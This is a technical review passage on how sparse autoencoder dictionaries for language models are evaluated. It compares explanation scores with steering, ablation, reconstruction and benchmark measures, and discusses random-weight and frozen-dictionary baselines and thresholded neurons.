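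A high explanation score doesn't reliably indicate high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between explanation scores and sensitivity across 2,061 latents from a dictionary of 1 million. Some of the mismatch comes from errors in the explanation scores, since most latents with high sensitivity but low scores looked interpretable on inspection.

Ten of the 15 examples used to generate new text for the test were the latent's strongest, and the other five came from a sample that favoured strong activations. A new passage counted as a success if the latent fired at all, however weakly. The averages therefore measure how reliably latents respond to text like their strongest examples, and provide little evidence about text that normally activates them weakly.

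Some of the lowest sensitivity scores may also be underestimates. Eight latents in the sample had explanation scores above 0.9 but didn't fire on any of their new passages. Three of them probably failed because the passages began with the words that should have activated the latent, leaving no earlier context. About 30% of the generated passages had five or fewer tokens before the target, and failures were more common among these.

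The lower sensitivity of wider dictionaries may matter less if other latents fire where one stays off. Anthropic found some evidence for this, especially in its wider dictionaries. One latent fired close to the word "brain" where the original brain science latent often didn't. Measuring one latent at a time would miss this, so a latent's low sensitivity doesn't prove that the dictionary has failed to capture the concept. But Anthropic's researchers couldn't account for every clear instance of their concepts, even with groups of interpretable latents.

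## Whether higher scores go with better dictionaries on other measures

Researchers also use dictionaries to change a model's output, to find where it represents a concept and to trace how it reaches an answer. Explanation scores only weakly predict how well a dictionary will do these jobs. Higher explanation scores tend to go with worse reconstruction of the model's activations, especially in narrow dictionaries.

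### Explanation scores and steering

Steering means amplifying a latent while a model writes, to change its output. If a latent's explanation is "cake", amplifying it should make the model write about cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether dictionaries with higher explanation scores also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on a middle layer in each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). For each model, they combined five designs (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) with six L0 values from about 50 to 820. Each dictionary's explanation score was its average on the SAEBench test over 100 random latents.

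To steer with a latent, they replaced the residual stream vector $x$ with

$$x + \alpha\, m\, v$$

where $v$ is the latent's decoder direction, $m$ is a scale such as its maximum activation, and $\alpha$ is the strength. They tried six strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. GPT-4o mini rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, or 0 if any of them is 0, so a model that just repeats "cake" scores nothing. Steering mostly worked badly, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 for the three models.

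Wang and colleagues compared the two scores using Kendall's rank coefficient, which depends only on how the dictionaries rank on each score.

| Dictionary | Explanation score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.12 |

Four dictionaries make six pairs. In four of the pairs, the dictionary with the higher explanation score also steers better. In the other two, A with B and C with D, it steers worse. Without ties, the coefficient is

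$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{4-2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

A value of 1 means that every pair agrees, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree.

For the 90 real dictionaries, the coefficient was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If two of them were compared, the one with the higher explanation score would be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

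Part of this association may come from the test itself. The concept that the judge looks for apparently comes from the same explanation that is scored in the SAEBench test, so a wrong explanation lowers both scores. But each score is based on only 100 latents, and random errors in either score pull the coefficient toward zero.

The association was much stronger in sparse dictionaries. The p-value in the table is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if the two scores were unrelated.

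| Approximate L0 | Kendall's coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Each row covers only 15 dictionaries, and only the value at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. The top rows matter most because researchers usually work with an L0 between 20 and 200.

However, each row mixes dictionaries from three models, so even the 0.54 could partly reflect differences between models. Qwen's dictionaries steered best on average. If they also had the highest explanation scores, that would raise the coefficient without helping anyone choose a dictionary for a given model. Within single models, the coefficient was 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.46 for Qwen, but these figures mix all six L0 values. The study gives no coefficient for dictionaries with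 the same model and L0, which is the comparison a researcher choosing between designs would need.

### Choosing latents that steer well

Wang and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because many latents barely affect the output. To find those that do, they amplified each latent tenfold after the neutral phrase "From my experience," and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed. They kept the latents that caused the largest changes, in either direction. Average steering scores were then between 0.29 and 0.40, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for an earlier selection method. Part of the improvement comes from choosing after seeing the results, because they tried several selections for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best.

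They report that the link with explanation scores then disappeared, with a coefficient of −0.07. But this coefficient compares explanation scores with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose dictionary A has a higher explanation score than dictionary B, and selection raises A's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40, a gain of 100%, and B's from 0.10 to 0.25, a gain of 150%. A still steers better, as the explanation scores would predict, even though B has the larger percentage gain. Dictionaries with higher explanation scores tended to start with higher steering scores, which makes a large percentage gain harder. The explanation scores were also still measured on each dictionary's random latents, not the selected ones.

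The result shows that explanation scores don't predict which dictionaries benefit most from selection. It is still unknown whether they predict steering among the selected latents.

Researchers also disagree about how well SAEs work for steering. Wang and colleagues took their steering test from AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than prompting the model. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

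### When a latent fires and what it does

The usual explanation describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. The decoder determines what the latent adds to the model, and training does not force a latent's encoder and decoder directions to point the same way. Later layers can also respond differently to this addition from one text to another. An explanation can therefore predict every activation correctly and still give the wrong idea of what amplifying the latent will do.

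*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two latents that fire on different text but have nearly the same effect. Both come from an SAE with 65,000 latents for Pythia 160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The researchers added each latent's decoder direction to a set of prompts at places where neither latent was active. Both additions made the token "aim" more likely, raising the model's raw score for it by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. The explanations "definite articles" and "possessives" could both score well even though neither mentions this shared effect.

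*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separately scores what activates a latent and how the latent affects the model's output. Both scores use the tokens that the latent's decoder direction would promote if later layers changed nothing. A latent that fires on those tokens has a high input score, and a latent that makes the model write them has a high output score. Latents with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. The input score, like an explanation score, depends on which text activates the latent, though the two are different measures.

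Some methods now write or test explanations of both what activates a latent and how it affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions written from a latent's effects were especially useful for steering. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests how well an explanation describes a latent's effect on the output by comparing text generated with that latent amplified to text generated with random latents amplified. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure how consistent a latent's effects are across contexts.

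Statistical methods for finding relevant latents have the same weakness when they rely only on activations. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), researchers estimated coefficients for latents without changing the model and took the ten latents per task with the largest coefficients. They then re-estimated those coefficients on new data and compared them with the effects of slight steering. The median coefficient was 130 to 400 times the median steering effect. The coefficient and the steering effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, where chance would give 50%.

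### Removing latents by score

Steering shows what happens when a latent is much more active than usual, while removing latents shows how much the model relies on their normal activity. Quirke and colleagues trained a binary transcoder on layer 9 of SmolLM2-135M, grouped all its latents by fuzzing score, and measured how removing each group changed the model's loss on 1,024 sequences. Only two groups, both with very high scores, had a larger effect than the rest.

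The groups had equal numbers of activations, not latents. One latent that fires on half of all tokens has as many activations as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1%. So the experiment shows that an activation of a badly explained latent usually matters about as much as an activation of a well explained one. But a badly explained latent may well matter more overall than a well explained one, because latents that fire on a large share of tokens tend to score badly. The experiment covers one layer of a small model, and its latents could only be on or off, so the result may not hold for ordinary dictionaries.

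*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives broader evidence, from more than 600 SAEs. The researchers calculated each latent's average share of the total activation on a token. A language model read the latent's explanation and ranked three passages by how strongly they would activate it. It ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares, compared with 64.1% for the rest and about 17% for guessing. The gap persisted when the researchers compared latents that fire equally often. Because of this gap, an average over random latents slightly overstates how well people can explain the activity they will see most. The test didn't measure the latents' effects on the output.

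### Reconstruction, probing and concept isolation

Karvonen and colleagues scored their SAEBench dictionaries on several other measures besides explanations. The table summarises how these changed with width and L0.

| Measure | What it tests | In wider dictionaries | At lower L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | Whether a model can use a latent's explanation to tell which passages activate it | Better | Often better |
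| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations | Better | Worse |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one or a few latents classify text by a labelled concept, such as sentiment | Little clear change | Best at a moderate L0 |
| Feature absorption | How far a latent for a broad concept misses cases that more specific latents have taken over | Worse | Worse |
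| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing the latents for one concept, such as gender, stops a biased classifier from using it to predict another, such as profession | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka | Often best at a moderate L0 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category | Worse in *Gemma Scope* | Worse |

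As dictionaries get wider, reconstruction and explanation scores improve, while absorption and the isolation of concepts mostly get worse. Feature splitting is a likely reason. If a wide dictionary spreads gender over many specialised latents, removing 20 of them leaves more of the concept behind. SCR scores still generally fell with width when Karvonen and colleagues removed other numbers of latents, from 5 to 500.

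A latent that fires on words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5% of them is an example of absorption. Tests on random passages rarely reveal such gaps, so explanation scores can rise while absorption gets worse.

Explanation scores and reconstruction both improve with width, but they move in opposite directions as L0 changes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found a rank correlation of −0.66 between the two across 246 of the SAEBench dictionaries. Among dictionaries with about 4,000 latents, the correlation was −0.88, so the most interpretable of several narrow dictionaries will usually be one of the least accurate at reconstruction.

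This matters for tasks that need an accurate reconstruction. One is RAVEL, a SAEBench test of whether swapping latents can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. RAVEL scores correlated with reconstruction at 0.97, and TPP scores at 0.77. In RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues didn't add back what the SAE had missed, so the model runs on the reconstruction alone and a poor reconstruction lowers the score directly.

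The pattern reversed on a test of removing dangerous biological knowledge from the model, where success correlated at 0.49 with explanation scores and −0.56 with reconstruction. Sparse probing and SCR scores were somewhat higher in dictionaries that ranked well on both explanations and reconstruction, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.46. None of these comparisons holds L0 constant, so the correlations may mostly reflect L0's effect on several measures at once.

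Quirke and colleagues' binary transcoders for SmolLM2-135M also had mixed results. They had higher unweighted explanation scores than continuous transcoders but were less faithful to the model. They did better on sparse probing in three of the four layers tested, including layer 9 (66.9% against 60.3%), but worse in the first layer (64.5% against 69.4%). Quirke and colleagues describe them as worse overall before further training, but the paper's table doesn't support this.

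### Noise and faults in the measures

Some of these measures are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions to calculate each dictionary's true quality. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores had almost no correlation with true quality at the standard setting of ten removed latents.

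Chanin also trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and found that SCR and TPP scores both got worse during training when the test removed 500 latents. That alone wouldn't prove the measures faulty, since longer training might increase absorption. Their ranking of a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones is stronger evidence of a fault, and it weakens SAEBench's finding that wider dictionaries isolate concepts less well. SAEBench's finding on absorption doesn't depend on SCR or TPP, and Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure.

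Sparse probing did better, tracking true quality reasonably well on the artificial data. A version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable measure in the audit. Chanin couldn't check explanation scores this way because the artificial directions have no meaning to describe in words.

Five repeats of the explanation test on one *Gemma Scope* dictionary suggest that two dictionaries' scores must differ by about 0.016 for a single run of each to tell them apart reliably. With only 100 latents per dictionary, as in the steering study, the scores would have to differ by about 0.05. Many of the dictionary pairs used to calculate the steering coefficient may differ by less than that.

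Chanin then ranked the same dictionaries by different measures and compared the rankings. For four dictionaries that differed in design and L0, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one training setting, it was 0.08, so a small lead on one measure gave almost no information about the others. Even broad agreement between measures is limited evidence of quality, because dictionaries with random parts can do well on several of them.

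## Scores of dictionaries built on random weights

If explanation scores reflect what a model has learned, they should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. In the largest model, the latents scored about as well as those from the trained version, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on average scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but fixed part of the SAE at or near random values, and one version scored almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This result is weaker evidence than it appears to be, because that version could still learn a great deal.

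### Models with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 32 latents active per token and 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, or about 262,000 for the largest model. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model unchanged |
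| Step 0 | Used the model's weights from before training began |
| Re-randomised | Replaced each weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights but replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise |

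In the noise control, a word such as "tasks" enters the model as a different vector each time it occurs, so the activations contain no information about the text. Explanations should therefore score no better than chance.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and scored the explanations, mainly with fuzzing. The researchers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one, so guessing still gives 0.5.

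In Pythia 6.9B, the scores of the trained model and the three random versions overlap, while the noise control stays near 0.5. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The researchers plot the scores but do not tabulate them, and they scored only 100 latents per SAE. A difference of about 0.04 in a single layer could therefore go unnoticed, although a gap as large as the one between latents and neurons in Gemma 2 9B would have been obvious.

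Training the SAEs on ten times as much data didn't change the pattern in the two models where the researchers tried it, and neither did changing the dictionary's width on Pythia 160M. On Pythia 1B, they also trained a much smaller dictionary, with twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and only four active per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard dictionary did, but its explanation scores were similar. The scores therefore couldn't be used to tell an untrained model from a trained one, or a dictionary that was far too small from a standard one.

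### Latents that respond to a single token

Similar averages can hide very different latents. Heap and colleagues expected latents from random models to be simpler, so they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They took the strongest examples of a latent and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The latent's token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

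A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation evenly among four tokens has an entropy of $\log 4$, and entropy rises further as the activation spreads over more tokens.

In trained models, entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers were less tied to single tokens. In random models, entropy was generally lower and didn't show this rise. One latent from layer 24 of a re-randomised Pythia 6.9B has "tasks" as the active token in all its top examples. Another, from layer 4, responds to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders", where the word has different meanings. Both come from an appendix that shows a small random sample of latents from this model. All nine latents from the random versions respond to a single token across their top three examples, compared with one of the three from the trained version.

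Latents in random models scored worse the more varied the tokens they responded to, as measured by entropy. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. One in layer 20 responds to the beginnings of surnames, including those of Angelina Jolie, Olivia Colman and Lena Dunham. It had a fuzzing score of 0.90, although its entropy was about as high as that of latents in the noise control.

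A random model and a trained model can have the same average score even when their latents differ. Suppose 80% of the random model's latents respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.60. Suppose 40% of the trained model's latents respond to single tokens and also score 0.95, while the rest are more complex and score 0.83. Both averages are about 0.88. Reporting scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy latents would show the difference.

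Entropy can't replace the explanation score. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents fire on unrelated tokens, so a high value may just mean that there is no pattern. A latent with low entropy may still reflect something the model learned. For example, Gao and colleagues' latent for "don't stop" and "can't stop" would have an entropy near 0 if it fired only on "stop", even though the model has to combine two words to activate it.

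### Why a random network can have interpretable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest that the text's own structure survives random weights. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sum of a few active concepts plus a little noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ lists how strongly each concept is present, with most entries near zero, and the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

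$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

After multiplication by $W$, the same few concepts are active, but in new directions. An SAE can look for these directions just as it would for the old ones, even if $W$ is random. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in a small example the structure remained visible after researchers passed the data through a random MLP.

Random networks may also create some sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known concepts in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both these data and Gaussian noise through a random MLP. SAEs could represent the concept data much more sparsely than the noise at the same accuracy before the MLP, but the difference was small after it. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers. Scores fall to chance in the noise control, which has no information about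 the text, so sparsity created by the network itself is probably not enough for a good score.

A model with random weights still carries information about the current token, as the shuffled one-layer model of 2023 did. If a latent in such a model fires on the token "tasks", an explanation that names the token is correct, and its high score isn't an error.

### Replies and contrary results

SAE researchers and other readers discussed the paper in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter argued that the scores are similar because single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain. They also described a latent that tracks position in the text, and argued that an SAE trained on a random transformer wouldn't find one like it. Another commenter blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse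 in quality. These commenters mostly accept the result but dispute what it implies about SAEs. Heap and colleagues largely agree with them, since they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Heap and colleagues describe the 2023 study of a one-layer transformer as distinguishing trained from random models, although the shuffled model had the higher median on that study's automated activation test.

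In response, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of both the final Pythia 1B model and its randomly initialized step-0 version. The trained model's latents scored only slightly higher on explanations but much higher on sparse probing, where the random model's SAEs did about as well as single dimensions of the residual stream, or worse.

Some of this difference comes from the models, not their dictionaries. A classifier applied directly to the residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so much of the information about a text can pass through random weights. The trained model's SAEs also scored higher on SCR, but the random model's SAEs scored higher on TPP. Neither result is strong evidence, because Chanin found serious faults in both measures.

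The difference between trained and random transformers is clearer for board games than for language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games considerably better with trained transformers than with random ones. They point out that many concepts in text are both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

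The results may also differ because of what the tests require. A chess transcript lists moves, and whether a knight stands on a particular square depends on many of them, so a latent for a single token can't provide that information. The chess study also compared latents with known facts about the board instead of scoring written explanations. This is good evidence that SAEs can find things a model has learned, but it doesn't show that explanation scores would have distinguished the trained model from the random one.

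### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether training the dictionary matters. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three partly random versions. The table shows their BatchTopK results at an L0 of 160. Causal editing scores come from RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others.

| Dictionary | What the researchers restricted | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
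|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions stayed random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions stayed random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation of each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the explanation to judge 50 activating and 50 random passages. The fully trained dictionary had an average score of 0.90 across 200 latents. The softly frozen version averaged 0.88 according to the paper's main text and 0.87 according to its abstract. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

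According to the abstract, random baselines match fully trained SAEs on explanations (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which was much worse at editing, and the editing score comes from the softly frozen decoder, which was worse at probing.

The difference in explanation scores is also too small for this test to measure well. Chanin's repeat runs imply that with 200 latents, two dictionaries need to differ by about 0.035 for a single run of each to tell them apart. The true difference could be 0.03 or zero. The study ran the other tests three times, including on a second layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three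 runs, the remaining comparisons don't show that the dictionaries were equally good. The paper reports no explanation scores for Llama.

Some of the editing scores close to those of full training mean little, because the score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing can therefore score about 0.5. In one setting on Llama, a frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for full training. Most frozen versions on Llama and the later Gemma layer scored close to 0.5. The softly frozen decoder's 0.73 on Gemma's layer 12 is well above this level and needs another explanation.

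### What a frozen dictionary can still learn

When the decoder is frozen, the encoder's 170 million weights can still learn when each latent should fire, so a good explanation score for that dictionary isn't surprising. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant test, and the resulting dictionary scored much worse. About 70% of its latents scored 0.7 or less, whereas the fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90. Training the encoder clearly helped on this measure.

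Even so, 30% is a lot for random directions. In Paulo and colleagues' random dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, only a quarter of units scored above 0.6 on fuzzing. The studies differ in model, sparsity and scorer, which may explain the gap. Random directions can also score higher because of what the model has learned. A trained model may place related words close together, so the few tokens furthest along a random direction may have something in common. Frozen dictionaries therefore test whether training the dictionary matters, but a random transformer is needed to test the effect of training the model.

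The softly frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $w_0$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the decoder can learn

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

This has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$, which is a strong match, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on Hugging Face describes the frozen parts as "never trained". That is true of the fully frozen decoder and encoder, but not of the softly frozen decoder, which had the best explanation and editing scores.

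Korznikov and colleagues argue that the limit leaves almost no chance of learning real concepts. They calculate that the probability that any of the 74,000 decoder directions can reach an arbitrary direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match with a concept, but not a similarity of 0.6. They also tried stricter limits. The second column below gives the highest similarity that a decoder direction can reach with a concept perpendicular to its starting point.

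| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest similarity to a new concept | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Editing scores fell only slightly as the limit tightened, which supports the view that this test doesn't require accurate decoder directions. But even the strictest version allows a similarity about 15 times the typical chance value. The researchers don't report explanation scores for the stricter versions.

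Korznikov and colleagues have better evidence that ordinary SAEs don't need to move far from their random start to reconstruct well. After 5% of training, one such SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, against a final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that many of their measures were most of the way to their final values after 10% of training. However, Korznikov and colleagues show the decoder's movement only for the first tenth of training, so their evidence doesn't establish where the directions end up.

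### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known directions to check which ones an SAE recovered. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. This is possible because a dictionary can rebuild the same vector from different directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered far more of the true ones.

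They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset whose features are correlated, as those of real models probably are. The table shows the average similarity between each true direction and the closest one the SAE learned, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Design | 20 active latents | 100 active latents | Explained variance with 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
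| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

TopK's success shows that poor recovery isn't inevitable for SAEs, even on data with correlated features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to the artificial setting, because on Gemma, partly frozen TopK dictionaries were again competitive with a fully trained one. But the Gemma result would be the same if TopK did recover real features and the tests couldn't detect it. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right, because Gemma's true features are unknown.

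## Neurons made as sparse as dictionary latents

Latents scored higher than neurons in early comparisons partly because researchers tested the two under different conditions. If researchers keep only the neurons in a layer that activate most strongly on each token, and treat positive and negative activations separately, the neurons' strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of latents. Latents still do better when a test covers weaker activations or very specific concepts.

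### How the comparisons differed

Six differences can affect the scores, and one of them favours neurons.

| Difference | How it arises | Usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | An ordinary neuron is active on a large share of tokens, a latent on very few | Latents |
| Sign | A gated neuron can mean one thing when positive and another when negative, while a latent is never negative | Latents |
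| Number of units | A layer may have 10,000 neurons and its dictionary 262,000 latents, which can specialise more | Latents |
| Sampling range | Tests on the strongest activations hide the weaker ones, where neurons tend to be less clear | Neurons |
| Rare units | Researchers leave out latents that fire too rarely to score, while almost every neuron fires often enough | Latents |
| Reconstruction | A dictionary fails to reproduce part of the activations, and explanation scores ignore that part | Latents |

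Sparsity and the number of units both affect how often a single unit fires, and units that fire rarely get an easier test when the non-activating passages are random. Paulo and colleagues partly corrected for this in Gemma 2 9B by keeping only the top 32 neurons, and latents still scored 0.14 higher on fuzzing. No study described below corrects for all six differences.

### Two units per neuron

In a gated MLP block, a neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ are two weighted sums of the block's input $x$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is roughly a product:

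$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}(g+u)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(g-u)^2$$

Strong activations of either sign mostly occur when $g$ is positive. In that case, a strong positive activation requires an input along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$, and a strong negative one requires an input along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these two directions are nearly perpendicular in the models they examined, so a neuron's positive and negative activations usually respond to different things. Positive and negative activations also push the block's output in opposite directions.

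After splitting the neurons by sign, the researchers kept the $k$ strongest on each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. A single cutoff for the whole model wouldn't work, because in some models activations are about ten times larger in late layers than in early ones.

This makes neurons much sparser, but not as sparse as the latents of a wide dictionary. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, or 20,480 units after the split. With $k$ at 64, the average unit is active on 0.31% of tokens. One public transcoder for this model has 262,000 latents with about 47 active per token, so its average latent is active on 0.018% of tokens, about one-seventeenth as often.

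Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two kinds of unit at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with the sort eval, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They ran two versions, giving the judge either the ten passages that activated each unit most strongly or one passage from each activation decile.

Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents in the version with the strongest activations. Across the full range, neurons scored clearly lower, especially with a higher $k$, which lets in weaker activations. These scores appear only in a plot. With 500 trials per setting and accuracy around 85%, a gap of less than about 0.045 could be chance, so there could still be a modest difference between neurons and latents in the strongest-activation version.

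### Thresholded neurons on SAEBench

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* scored neurons with the same software that researchers use for SAEs. It treated the hidden layer of the MLP block as a dictionary, with the neurons as its latents, and tested that layer both unchanged and with only the ten strongest neurons kept on each token. The table shows results for a middle layer of each model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the block's output that the units reproduce.

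| Units | Explanation score, Gemma 2 2B | Explanation score, Llama 3.1 8B | Explained variance, Gemma | Sparse probing, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | – | 0.637 | 0.854 |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.160 | 0.768 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 1.000 | 0.827 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 | 1.000 | 0.798 |

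When only ten neurons were kept, about 85% of the gap between neurons and SAE latents disappeared in both models. The remaining gap of 0.01 is too small to establish with a single run of this test.

The raw scores make all the units look more alike than they are, because always answering "non-activating" already earns about 0.71 on SAEBench's usual mix of passages, the same as the unchanged Gemma neurons. (The paper describes a mix with fewer activating passages, for which that baseline would be 0.86, higher than every score in the table. This may be an error in the description.)

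In this comparison, the neurons were sparser than the SAE latents, which made their test easier. Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons in the layer, so with ten active at once the average neuron fires on about 0.11% of tokens. The SAE has about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 100, so its average latent fires on about 0.6%. SAEBench also draws its activating passages mostly from strong activations, where neurons do best. These two differences probably explain much of why the large gap found in Gemma 2 9B, where the test covered every activation decile, didn't appear here.

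The ten neurons left after thresholding reproduce only 16% of the variation in the block's output, compared with 70% for the SAE, partly because the SAE has about ten times as many active units per token. The neurons also do worse on sparse probing than neurons with random weights. So their strongest activations are fairly easy to explain, but they leave out most of what the block adds to the residual stream.

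Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced every MLP block in a model with its top-$k$ neurons. The neurons reconstructed the blocks' outputs poorly and changed the model's predictions a lot. After the researchers trained a linear correction for each layer, the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, even though they still reconstructed the outputs less accurately. This comparison isn't quite fair to the transcoders, because the researchers trained the correction to preserve predictions but didn't retrain the transcoders to do so.

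*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a human test. One of the researchers looked at the ten passages that most strongly activated each of 200 units from Gemma 2 2B, in shuffled order and without knowing where each unit came from.

| Units (50 of each) | Responds to a surface pattern, such as one word | Responds to a broader concept | No clear pattern |
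|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

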